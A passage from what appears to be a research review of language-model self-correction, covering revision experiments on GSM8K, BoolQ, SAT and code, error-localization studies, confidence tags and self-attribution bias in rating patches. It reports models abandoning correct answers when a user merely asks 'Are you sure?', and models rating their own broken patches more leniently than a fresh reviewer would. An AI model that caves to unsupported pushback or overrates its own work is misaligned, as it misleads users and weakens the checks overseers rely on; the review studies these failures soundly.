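| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

GPT-3.5's gain of 14 points on CommonSenseQA, from 75.8% to 89.7%, is weak evidence that the model corrected anything, because random guessing could produce most of the gain once the answer key shows which answers are wrong. The questions have five options. A program that guessed again among the remaining options, without reading the question, each time the key marked its answer wrong would fix a quarter of the wrong answers in the first round and a third of the rest in the second, or half of them in all. Starting from 75.8%, it would reach about 88%.

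Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 lost almost half of its accuracy on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in this test often look relevant, so asking the model to find problems with its answer nudges it toward one of them. On GSM8K, which has no answer options, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time and lost little accuracy.

The experiments also varied the wording of the revision prompt. Llama 2 70B scored 62.0% on GSM8K before revising. After one round of revision, it scored 43.5% when the prompt told it to assume the answer could be right or wrong and to report any serious problems, and 58.0% when the prompt asked it to verify the answer and explain. GPT-4 Turbo started at 91.5% and scored 88.0% and 91.0% with the same two prompts. None of the wordings improved accuracy on GSM8K, though with samples of 200 questions, the difference between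 91.5% and 91.0% is a single question.

Letting several copies of a model criticize each other raised accuracy, but less than a majority vote did. In the debate method that Huang and colleagues tested, three copies of GPT-3.5 read each other's solutions and answered again. After two rounds, which took nine responses, the copies scored 83.0% on GSM8K, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. A majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%, so the debate seems to have worked mainly as a less efficient form of voting.

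Kamoi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a 2024 survey of the wider literature. They found no study that showed a prompted model reliably correcting its best first answers on general tasks, and the negative results they surveyed cover programming, planning and graph coloring as well as arithmetic. They identified feedback as the bottleneck, since models revised well when they received reliable information about their errors. The exceptions were tasks whose answers can be split into parts and checked separately. If a question asks for a list of names, for example, a model can check each name individually, which is easier than judging the whole list. The survey predates nearly all reasoning models, which think at length before answering.

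### What a bare challenge does

In the FlipFlop experiment from *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023), a model answers a classification question, and a simulated user questions the answer without giving evidence against it. The model then confirms or changes its answer, without having to say what it thinks is wrong. The user challenges both right and wrong answers. The experiment included 67,640 such conversations with ten models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, on seven tasks. On average the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 points.

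The drop in scores depended heavily on how the challenge was worded. "Are you absolutely certain about that?" lowered scores by 7.2 points on average and "Are you sure?" by 8.1, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered them by 22.9. People who object to an answer often have a reason, so a model that gives way to the last challenge may be deferring to the user rather than misjudging its own work. The two neutral questions are therefore a better measure of the effect of reconsidering, and the losses they produced are still large.

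All ten models were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, so the challenge did bring out some real doubt. GPT-4 abandoned 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, a ratio of almost three to one. That ratio was too low to help a model that had been right 88.4% of the time, because it had more than seven right answers for every wrong one. The changes spoiled about 9 answers in every 100 and could have repaired at most 3.5, even if every replacement for a wrong answer had been correct. GPT-4's measured accuracy fell by 6.4 points.

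### Revision across 29 open models

The broadest test of plain revision is Zhang's, from September 2026. It covers 29 models with openly available weights and up to 123 billion parameters, among them Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, OLMo 3.1 and several distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. Besides GSM8K, Zhang used BoolQ, which has yes/no questions about a passage, and Corr2Cause, which asks whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. (A setting here is one model on one benchmark.)

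The BoolQ results fit the break-even condition. The models' initial accuracy was between 78% and 91%, so they had many more right answers to lose than errors to fix. Llama 3.1 70B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 5.4% of its right ones, and its accuracy fell because this came to 122 repairs and 159 losses. OLMo 3.1 32B corrected only 20.7% of its wrong answers, but it gained 1.7 points because it spoiled only 1.4% of its right ones.

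The GSM8K results are harder to interpret. The largest gain, Llama 3.1 8B's 25.5 points, started from an accuracy of 17.4%. The model corrected 381 wrong answers and spoiled 44 right ones, or 19.1% of those it had. But 17.4% is far below what such a model can do on these problems, given that the slightly older Llama 3 8B started at 71.0% in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. Qwen2.5 7B started at 21.7% in Zhang's runs, whereas Mirzaei got 88.7% from the same model with one pass of step-by-step reasoning on a sample of GSM8K. By the standard that Kamoi and colleagues set, a gain from such a low start is weak evidence about self-correction. Part of the gain may come from fixing the answer's format rather than its reasoning, because Zhang's program counted any answer it couldn't read as wrong.

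Accuracy changed by less than one point in 17 of the 28 GSM8K settings. The models may have judged their answers well, or the procedure may have rarely let them change anything. For OLMo 3 7B, the records suggest the cause was the procedure, which kept the first answer unless the model's response clearly indicated a change. The model explicitly kept 869 of its 1,319 answers, the procedure kept another 432 by default, and the number of correct answers was 533 both before and after.

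A different problem with Corr2Cause is that a model can almost certainly score 84.77% by always saying that the claim doesn't follow. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B all got exactly this score with their first answers, which is very unlikely unless they gave the same answer throughout. Hardly any model beat it, before or after revision. Qwen3-Coder 30B rose from 56.1% to 83.7% after revision. It may have reasoned better about causes the second time, but it may equally have taken the revision prompt, which asked whether the statements logically support the hypothesis, as a hint to say no.

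Zhang also measured the effect of wording directly by giving eleven models five different revision prompts on BoolQ, with their first answers held fixed. One prompt was neutral, two urged the model to keep its answer, and two urged it to switch. Average accuracy fell under all five, but least under the neutral one. Urging the models more strongly to switch added more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right. This is the cleanest comparison in the study because only the instruction changed, but it covers just one benchmark and Zhang gives no error margins for it.

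Zhang reports that raw answers were available to recheck for only two of the 82 settings. The other results come from saved summaries of runs that differed in their prompts, token limits and rules for accepting a change. In one of the two rechecked runs, Phi-4-reasoning-plus hit its limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens on 650 of its first attempts, so for many problems the experiment compares one interrupted line of reasoning with another. A separate plot shows Llama 3.1 70B dropping from about 35% to 8% on GSM8K, but the summary behind the main results shows a slight rise, and Zhang could not establish how the two are related. The counts of gains and losses are good evidence that the effect of revision varies widely, but they are unreliable for any particular model.

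### Tasks where checking is easy

If models fail at self-correction because they judge their answers badly, they should do better where judging is easy. Stav and colleagues tested this in 2026 with Boolean satisfiability (SAT) puzzles. A puzzle is a list of conditions such as "x1 is true or x2 is false", and a solution assigns true or false to every variable so that all the conditions hold. Finding a solution can take a long search, but anyone can check one by going down the list.

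| Model | SAT, first answer | SAT, after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0% | 100% |

All five models improved, and they spoiled few right answers. On SAT, DeepSeek V3.1 spoiled about 0.5% of its right answers and corrected 68% of its wrong ones. On the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam, the same model spoiled 63% of its right answers and corrected 17% of its wrong ones. Both rates depend on the task as well as the model, and an estimate of the share of right answers spoiled, measured on one task, can be off by a factor of a hundred on another.

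Stav and colleagues then looked for the same pattern among the 23 kinds of problem in BBEH. They had two other models rate how easy each kind was to check and how much reasoning it needed. Both ratings correlated with the average gain from revision (0.65 for ease of checking and 0.54 for reasoning). Zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house, gained 16.2 points. Movie recommendations, which the models rated low on both, lost 4.3 points.

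The correlation with reasoning may simply reflect a difference between the prompts. For the open-ended part of BBEH, the first prompt told the model to act as "a precise short-answer engine", while the revision prompt asked for reasoning followed by an answer. Logic puzzles are much easier to solve when the reasoning is written out, so the second prompt could improve answers even if the model didn't find a mistake in its first attempt. Stav and colleagues checked that their revision prompts added no new facts about the task, but that doesn't rule out a benefit from letting the model reason. They did not compare revision with majority voting, or with a fresh attempt that used the revision instructions from the start.

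Nearly every experiment of this design needs a comparison in which the model tries the problem again without seeing its first answer. Without that comparison, even a full record of which answers revision fixed and spoiled doesn't show that the model noticed a mistake, because a model that ignored its first answer and solved the problem again would also fix some errors and introduce others. On SAT, the low harm rates suggest that the models were checking their answers. Mistral Large solved only about a third of the puzzles at first but kept 94% of its correct solutions, which seems unlikely if it was starting over each time.

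A high revision rate isn't a reliable warning sign. In the word game Codenames, where one player gives a one-word clue for several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue on 98.7% of turns and scored slightly worse. Stav and colleagues suggest treating such a rate as a sign that the prompt needs work, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85% of its clues and scored better.

### Repairing code blind

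Most of these experiments stop after one or two rounds, whereas a coding agent may review the same file many times. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) studied what happens if a model keeps looking for bugs with no outside signal for when to stop. It tested two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on correct and incorrect C++ programs that people had submitted to programming contests. In each round the model saw only the current program, without test results, a record of its earlier edits or a description of the contest problem, so it had to infer the program's purpose from the code. Hidden tests scored the program after each round.

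The model either rewrote the whole file or made a single edit, in which it named the most important bug and gave replacement lines. The table shows the rates per round when the model always chose its most probable next token.

| Model and edit format | Recovery, correct start | Harm, correct start | Recovery, incorrect start | Harm, incorrect start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, single edits | 6.2% | 29.3% | 2.3% | 26.1% |
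| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole file | 4.0% | 16.5% | 10.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, single edits | 4.1% | 42.4% | 0.4% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, whole file | 1.6% | 9.9% | 1.9% | 6.3% |

("Correct start" means that the program passed the tests before the first round.)

In runs that began with a correct program, Qwen2.5 7B with single edits had a harm rate of 42.4% and a recovery rate of 4.1%. Recovery exceeded harm only when Gemini rewrote whole files that had started out wrong. When the models sampled their words with some randomness, harm exceeded recovery in every setting.

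Even the 4.1% repair rate overstates Qwen's ability to fix programs, because it comes from runs that began with correct programs, where Qwen could repair only errors it had introduced itself. In runs that began with a contestant's wrong program, the rate was 0.4%. The difference also shows why the ceiling formula would be misleading here, since it treats all broken programs alike. A program that Qwen broke one round earlier may need only one line restored, while a contestant's wrong program may need a different algorithm.

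Some runs never reached a stable version. In one, Gemini removed a "+ 1" from the formula for a length, then put it back in the next round, giving a reason both times. A model that can't see its earlier edits can't detect that it is repeating them. Such cycles were more common with single edits than with whole-file rewrites. Some alternated between a version that passed the tests and one that failed, so whether the user got a working program depended on when the loop stopped.

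Wang-Lin and colleagues also studied the internal activations of Qwen2.5 7B. They averaged the activations for programs the model confidently classified as buggy, did the same for those it confidently classified as clean, and took the difference between the two averages. This gave them a direction in the model's internal state that tracks how strongly it judges code to be buggy. Pushing the activations along this direction made the model reject a correct program that prints "Hello, World!", while pushing them the opposite way made it accept a program that misprints the greeting as "Hello, Word!".

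The direction therefore represents the model's judgment of the code, which may not match whether the code works. Lowering the model's suspicion stopped all editing, so every correct program stayed intact but none of the incorrect ones were fixed. Raising it didn't improve the model's debugging, and runs ended early because the model tried to replace lines that weren't in the file. Adjusting a model's suspicion can't help much if it suspects working and broken programs alike.

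It is uncertain how far these results apply to real coding agents. Larger models may well do less damage, and an agent normally knows what the program is supposed to do and can run it, which changes the task considerably. The experiment is most relevant to automatic review steps that pass code along without its purpose or history.

However, adding context does not solve the problem by itself. Reitich had a model revise 357 short programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the prompt also included helper material from a second model, it broke 100. Because every program started out correct, the experiment doesn't show whether the same material would help fix broken ones.

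### Newer and stronger models

In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), Liu and Meng tested repeated self-revision with seven models, several of them commercial, on GSM8K, the harder mathematics test MATH, and StrategyQA, whose yes/no questions take several steps to answer. Accuracy rose by 3.4 points for o3-mini and 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, didn't change for o4-mini, and fell for the other four, including GPT-5. The models that didn't lose accuracy were those that changed fewer than 0.5% of their right answers to wrong ones, and Liu and Meng treat this rate as a sharp boundary between helpful and harmful revision.

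The boundary can't be general, since OLMo 3.1 32B gained accuracy on BoolQ with a harm rate of 1.4%. But the break-even condition does predict a boundary near zero for accurate models on familiar tests. The most accurate of Li's three models, from DeepSeek, solved 94% of its problems and corrected 16.7% of its errors, a smaller share than either of the weaker models corrected. At those rates, revision lowers accuracy once the harm rate passes about 1.1%.

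Liu and Meng also found that a prompt could prevent the harm. GPT-4o-mini had been losing 6.2 points over repeated rounds. Telling it to verify its answer first cut its harm rate, or how often it changed right answers to wrong ones, from 2% to 0%. But it gained only 0.2 points, because it fixed so few wrong answers.

More structured prompts may correct more errors. In Chain-of-Verification, a model writes questions that test its own answer, answers them, and then revises. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) tested this method with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three sets of hard questions. The model corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers and changed 7.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, revision raises accuracy on tests where fewer than about 84% of the first answers are right, and lowers it on easier tests.

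The difficulty of the individual problem seems to matter for stronger models too. In the 2026 study *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly repaired their own programs, and recovery depended overwhelmingly on the task. None of the experiments in this group covers the strongest models of late 2026.

The most recent models in the group sometimes failed to choose the right answer even when they had already produced it. *The Self-Verification Cliff*, also from 2026, had models answer each of 86 competition mathematics problems eight times and then choose among their own answers. GPT-5.4-mini produced a right answer at least once for 47 of the problems but chose one for only 36. Its choices achieved 36% of the gain that a perfect judge would have achieved with the same answers, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's choices achieved 43%.

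## Experiments that separate finding an error from fixing it

When revision fails, the final score does not show whether the model overlooked its error or noticed it and couldn't fix it. To distinguish these cases, researchers keep the error the same and change one thing about how they present it to the model. They might tell the model which step is wrong, write a low confidence rating beside that step, or move the error from the model's own response into a user's message. If the model then corrects the error more often, the original condition was part of what prevented the correction.

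### Giving away the location of the error

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding and repairing errors separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. PaLM 2 Unicorn, a large Google model of the time, wrote 2,186 step-by-step solutions to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words and working out who holds which object after a series of swaps. For four of the five, human annotators with no special expertise marked the first faulty step, and they agreed almost perfectly. A solution can contain a faulty step and still reach the right answer. In one, the model drops "hypochlorite" from a partial list at step four but puts all four words in the right order at the end.

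Five models then had to identify the first faulty step or report that there was none. GPT-4 had the best overall score, 52.9%, when it judged the steps one at a time. PaLM 2 Unicorn reached at most 24.7% on solutions it had written itself. Reasoning about each step before judging it helped on some puzzles and hurt on others. With this method, GPT-4 scored 90.7% on puzzles about swapped objects and 10.3% on logical deduction. More elaborate checking also produced more false alarms on error-free solutions.

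In the repair test, a program cut off PaLM 2's solution just before the faulty step and had the model rewrite that step, with some randomness, until it differed from the original or eight tries had failed. The model then finished the solution, without being told in words where its error was. As a control, the program did the same at a randomly chosen step.

| Puzzle | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers lost, true location | Right answers lost, random location |
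|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Swapped objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0.0% | 8.9% |
| Bracket matching | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Using the true error location fixed between 1.7 and 3.5 times as many wrong answers as using a random one, which is good evidence that location matters. "Can correct them" is still a generous summary, since between 56% and 82% of the wrong answers stayed wrong. The procedure also deletes the faulty text and rules out repeating the same step, so it resembles a fresh attempt from the last sound step more than the correction of an existing mistake.

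*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that left the wrong answer in view. A model told only that its answer was wrong corrected 16.9% of its errors. Hints pointing to the suspicious passages raised this to between 19.1% and 19.9%, which the paper describes as close to the result with the true error locations. Tyen and colleagues used different models and problems, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that pointing out an error helps much less than removing it. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) also reports that models correct more errors when they resume from a point before the error. They find that point more reliably when they have written their reasoning as separate steps. In unbroken text, models with 14 billion or more parameters more often pointed to a place after the first error,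 which leaves that error in the text.

Even a perfect locator is subject to the break-even condition. Using the rates for swapped objects, Tyen and colleagues calculate that their procedure would raise a model that starts at 50% accuracy to 68.6% but lower one that starts at 99% to 92.8%. The second figure rests on only 45 right answers and is probably too low, since a model that accurate would presumably have fewer faulty steps behind its right answers. An imperfect locator does worse. In simulations, gains exceeded losses on most of the puzzles once the locator was right about 60% to 70% of the time, which is far more often than PaLM 2 was.

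The claim that models cannot find errors describes the models of 2023 better than newer ones, at least on puzzles this simple. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that reasoning models locate these errors better than ordinary models of similar or larger size, with close to perfect scores on some of the puzzles.

### Inserting doubt at the faulty step

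Theron left the faulty step in place and changed only the confidence written next to it. The experiment used four open, non-reasoning models: Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and the 14.7-billion-parameter Phi-4. The models made 15,200 attempts at problems from GSM8K and MATH. After every step, they wrote down, as percentages, their confidence in that step and their confidence that everything so far was right.

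Theron kept only the problems that a model solved in 15% to 85% of its usable attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 then looked for the first faulty step and located 2,017 errors. It could see the reference solution but not the confidence ratings. Theron checked 30 attempts blind and agreed with its choice in 28.

The ratings barely registered the errors. At the first faulty step, average confidence that everything so far was right was 95.1% for Qwen, 97.2% for Llama, 99.2% for Mistral and 99.9% for Phi-4. Llama's rating fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of its errors, but it also fell that far at 4.1% of comparable sound steps. In the other three models, such drops occurred at 1.6% of errors or fewer. When Theron compared steps at the same position in a solution, the AUROC was between 0.500 and 0.561. Holding the position fixed is necessary because every step after the first error counted as off track.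 Errors therefore pile up late in a solution, and the step number alone gave an AUROC of about 0.7, better than any of the models' ratings. (These are ratings of single steps in short solutions, whereas other studies measure confidence over whole agent tasks.)

To test whether the models would respond to doubt if they expressed it, Theron cut solutions off immediately after the faulty step, replaced both ratings with 95%, 50% or 10%, and had the same model finish the solution eight times. Another version kept the original ratings and added "Wait, I think Step k contains an error" after them, with the step's number in place of k. Theron also put the 95% and 10% ratings on correct steps to measure the harm from false alarms. There were 27,568 continuations in total. The table gives the share that ended in the right answer under plain instructions.

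| Model | Faulty step, 95% tag | Faulty step, 10% tag | Faulty step, "Wait" | Sound step, 95% tag | Sound step, 10% tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 37.0% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 35.2% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 13.3% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 43.0% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

Replacing the 95% tag with a 10% tag raised correction by between 3.7 points (Mistral) and 22.5 points (Phi-4). Both tags had the same format and contained no information about what was wrong, so the stated doubt must have caused the difference. The same change lowered accuracy after sound steps by 3.5 to 18.1 points. Theron also ran every test with an added rule requiring the model to re-examine its work whenever its rating fell below 50%. With that rule, Phi-4 corrected 38.5% of its errors after a 10% tag, but Llama's accuracy after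 sound steps fell from 76.2% to 53.4%.

If doubt only prompted a careful check, sound steps would survive it. In these models doubt seems to work more as an instruction to change something, so its value depends on whoever supplies it. Theron works out how reliable that source must be. Inserting doubt pays if

share of alarms that are true > loss on sound steps / (loss on sound steps + gain on faulty steps)

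Under plain instructions, the threshold is 36% for Qwen, 45% for Phi-4, 56% for Llama and 67% for Mistral. Any system that uses a confidence score to trigger correction has to meet such a threshold, which is harder in long solutions. If a monitor raises a false alarm on 5% of sound steps and the real error is at step six, a false alarm will come first 23% of the time.

Theron concludes that detection is the bottleneck. The experiment supports this for the confidence that a model writes down as it works, though Theron notes that the model's internal probabilities might reflect errors that the written percentages do not. The evidence that models repair errors well is weaker. Theron writes that fewer than 40% of the errors were repaired under any condition. Phi-4's 43.0% is slightly above that, but most errors went unrepaired even when the model was explicitly warned about the step containing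 the error.

Discarding the faulty solution and starting again would probably have worked better than every attempt to repair it. Theron's counts imply that fresh attempts at the selected problems reached the right answer about 61% of the time for Qwen, 55% for Llama, 42% for Mistral and 60% for Phi-4. The comparison somewhat favors fresh attempts, because the problems a model fails most often contribute more of the faulty steps, but the gap is wide enough that the conclusion probably holds.

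The experiment also does not test the coverage limit, because it uses only problems that the model solves in at least 15% of its attempts. Theron excluded problems that the model never solves for a good reason, since failing to repair them would be uninformative about the tags. But a model with a success rate of at least 15% on a problem will almost certainly solve it at least once in 50 tries, so coverage on this set is close to 100% by construction. Only 177 of Qwen's 550 problems and 25 of Phi-4's 400 met the condition. The experiment therefore compares detection with repair only on problems that the base model can already solve, and it does not estimate how many of an agent's failures are on problems that the base model cannot solve.

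### Why a better model may fix fewer of its errors

Li seems to contradict Tyen and colleagues on whether telling a model where an error is helps the model fix it. When a prompt included a hint about the error's location, GPT-3.5's recovery rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5%, and Claude 3 Haiku's fell from 29.1% to 12.8%. Li reports that hints hurt every model, but the paper's counts show that the DeepSeek model recovered from 8 of its 30 errors with hints, up from 5 without them.

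The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Tyen and colleagues gave the models the true location of the error, whereas Li's hints were the models' own guesses. A wrong guess directs the model to rework a sound step and implies that the faulty one is fine. Together the results suggest that a true location helps and that a model's own guess can be worse than no location, which again suggests that these older models have more trouble finding errors than fixing them.

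Li's main claim is an "accuracy-correction paradox", in which DeepSeek, the most accurate of the three models, fixed the smallest share of its errors. But DeepSeek made only 30 errors. The 95% confidence interval for the share it fixed runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both weaker models, so Li's data alone can't establish the paradox. The pattern does appear elsewhere, for instance in the 2024 results from Yang, Zhang and colleagues, where GPT-4 Turbo fixed a smaller share of its GSM8K errors than Llama 3 8B did.

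To explain this, Li proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors of set-up or logic, while weaker ones make calculation slips that are easy to fix on a second look. However, Claude 3 Haiku corrected the largest share of its errors of the three models, even though 63% of them were errors of set-up or logic, compared with 38% for GPT-3.5. The labels are also doubtful, because each model classified its own errors, and the same models' guesses about where the errors were did more harm than good.

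A selection effect could produce the paradox without any difference in depth. Suppose a test has 90 ordinary problems and 10 hard ones. A weaker model solves an ordinary problem on 70% of its attempts and a hard one on 10%. For a stronger model, the rates are 99% and 20%. Each model just tries again on each problem it failed.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary problems missed at first | 27 | 0.9 |
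| Hard problems missed at first | 9 | 8 |
| Problems solved on the second try | 19.8 | 2.5 |
| Recovery rate | 55% | 28% |

The stronger model is better at both kinds of problem, but its recovery rate is half as high because nearly all the problems it has left to fix are hard. The same arithmetic applies if the models do check their work, provided hard problems are also harder to correct.

Selection is the simpler explanation, so researchers should rule it out before appealing to depth. They could do this by comparing the models on the same problems. If GPT-3.5 also corrected few of its errors on the 30 problems that DeepSeek missed, then those problems were hard for both models. Li doesn't report that comparison. The two explanations may also overlap, since a problem can be hard because it is easy to misread. Either way, an agent's designer can expect a better base model to make fewer errors,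 but to be less likely to correct those that remain when it checks its work.

### The same error in someone else's words

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) changed only where the error appeared. In one condition, the model's own response already contained a wrong answer, and the model continued from there. In the other, the user's message contained the same text, and the model wrote a new response. For example, when the model's response already said that 1 + 1 is 3, the model ended the response without comment. When the user made the same claim, the model replied that the answer was 2.

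Tsui tested 14 open models that either had no reasoning mode or had it switched off. The table gives the average share of cases in which they reached the right answer.

| Test | Error in own response | Error in user's message | Own response, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K solutions with a planted error | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics, with errors by other models | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

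The "blind spot" is the proportional drop in a model's correction rate when an error is in its own output rather than in a user's message. It averaged 64.5% across the models and tests. Since the models could fix the same errors in a user's message, lack of knowledge can't explain the difference. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Claude Sonnet 4, one of two commercial models in the study, had a blind spot of 41.4%, while reasoning models had small or negative ones. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples, which for non-reasoning models almost never show a model correcting itself.

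Tsui acknowledges that moving the error into the user's message also moves it into an earlier turn, which weakens the comparison. A response that reads "The answer is 3" looks finished, so the model will most likely stop there. A user's question needs a reply, which gives the model a chance to solve the problem from scratch. Some of the blind spot may therefore come more from when models stop writing than from leniency toward their own work. The success of "Wait" fits this explanation, since a model is unlikely to stop right after that word.

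Measurements of model activations suggest that more than one mechanism is involved. Tsui averaged the difference in activations between the two placements and used it to shift Llama 3.1 8B's activations toward those it has when the error comes from a user. This raised correction of planted GSM8K errors from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations in that direction, so it must work mainly through a different mechanism.

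Later studies found similar effects of placement. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) describes an instruction that fails to prompt a correction when it appears in the middle of the model's reasoning but succeeds when it arrives as a user's message. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) finds that whether a model openly flags a wrong claim depends on whether the claim is labeled as the model's own or as coming from an outside source. But its test set contained only wrong claims, so it could not measure how often relabeling makes a model "correct" a right one. Tsui's tests have the same limitation. Theron's results for sound steps suggest that this could happen often.

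### Planted errors and real ones

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They let a model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, had Llama 3.1 405B alter a detail, such as a decimal point or an operator, and then had the first model continue as though it had written the altered text. They describe the recovery as robust.

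| Model | GSM8K, undisturbed | GSM8K, after a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% |

"Robust" describes only the last row of the table, since the other models in the study lost 61.6 points on average. These figures largely agree with Tsui's finding that ordinary models miss most errors planted in their own text, while models trained to reason at length recover from far more. Silver and colleagues also show that ordinary models sometimes recover without prompting. In one solution, Llama 3.3 70B began to use an altered overtime rate of 1.5, noted that the problem gives 1.2, and recalculated. Recovery may also be easier in their design than on Tsui's trivial questions, because a model in the middle of a calculation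 has to keep writing and may run into the contradiction.

A right answer after a planted error doesn't prove that the model detected the error, because the model may have just continued from the correct value. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) counts these silent bypasses separately and finds actual corrections in 27% of continuations.

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. When asked, most of the models could identify that a passage of reasoning dealt with a different question, but when the same passage appeared at the start of their own thinking, they tended to continue it, and their accuracy dropped sharply. Short irrelevant openings disrupted larger models more than smaller ones. Appending "But wait, let me think again"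 raised accuracy considerably when the planted reasoning contained mistakes, but accuracy stayed far below what the models achieved from scratch.

In the same study, the models were substantially worse at recognizing a flawed solution than at solving the problem themselves. For these models and problems, then, a fresh attempt would be a better use of effort than checking an existing solution.

Planted errors are also usually easier for a model to fix than its real ones, which affects every estimate of how well models repair errors. A planted error usually sits in a problem the model would have solved, so the model has the knowledge to fix it, whereas its real errors occur mostly at the limits of its competence. Tsui took mistakes that models had made on their own and presented them in a user's message. The models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them.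 Qwen2.5 7B corrected 89.5% of the errors planted in GSM8K solutions but only 6.4% of its own mathematical errors, or 12.5% excluding olympiad-level problems.

Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on the errors that models know enough to catch, which is fair because a model may fail to correct an error for reasons other than ignorance. The blind spot also seems to explain only a small part of why these models fail to fix their real mistakes. Changing who appears to have made the error worked well on planted errors but left about nine in ten real ones uncorrected. This is consistent with a limit set by the base model's competence, although the test covers only small models.

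### Judging code in a fresh context

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested how placement affects a stronger model's ability to detect its own real errors. GPT-5 wrote patches for software bugs from SWE-bench and rated how likely they were to be correct, and the project's tests determined which patches worked. GPT-5's ratings separated working patches from broken ones with an AUROC of 0.99 when it saw its patch in a fresh context, as part of a user's message. The AUROC was 0.92 when it rated the patch in a later turn of the same conversation and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response.

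An AUROC of 0.89 is still good, but most of the decline came from higher ratings for broken patches, the ones a reviewer needs to catch. The exact values may not apply to ordinary work, because Khullar and colleagues selected bugs that a weaker model, Llama 70B, had failed to fix.

The result gives some support to Brilliant's rule of thumb that a fresh copy of the model should do the checking. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in both conversational formats in which GPT-5 had performed worse. A developer who tested a reviewing model only on other models' code would therefore miss the problem.

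## Measurements of whether models' uncertainty tracks their errors

Khullar and colleagues measured GPT-5's uncertainty by asking it to rate its own patches. Researchers can also estimate a model's uncertainty from the probabilities it assigns to its words, from disagreement among repeated answers, or from its internal activations. These signals usually rank right answers above wrong ones more often than chance. On long agent tasks, however, their advantage over chance has been small, and some agents' forecasts of their own success have been less informative than the number of steps they had taken.

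### How each signal is computed

Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The entropy of this distribution, −Σ p log₂ p, is 0 bits if one token has all the probability and 1 bit if two tokens are equally likely. Averaging the entropy over an answer gives a measure of uncertainty with almost no extra computation, since the model already produces the probabilities. However, not every provider returns these probabilities, and the measure mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording.

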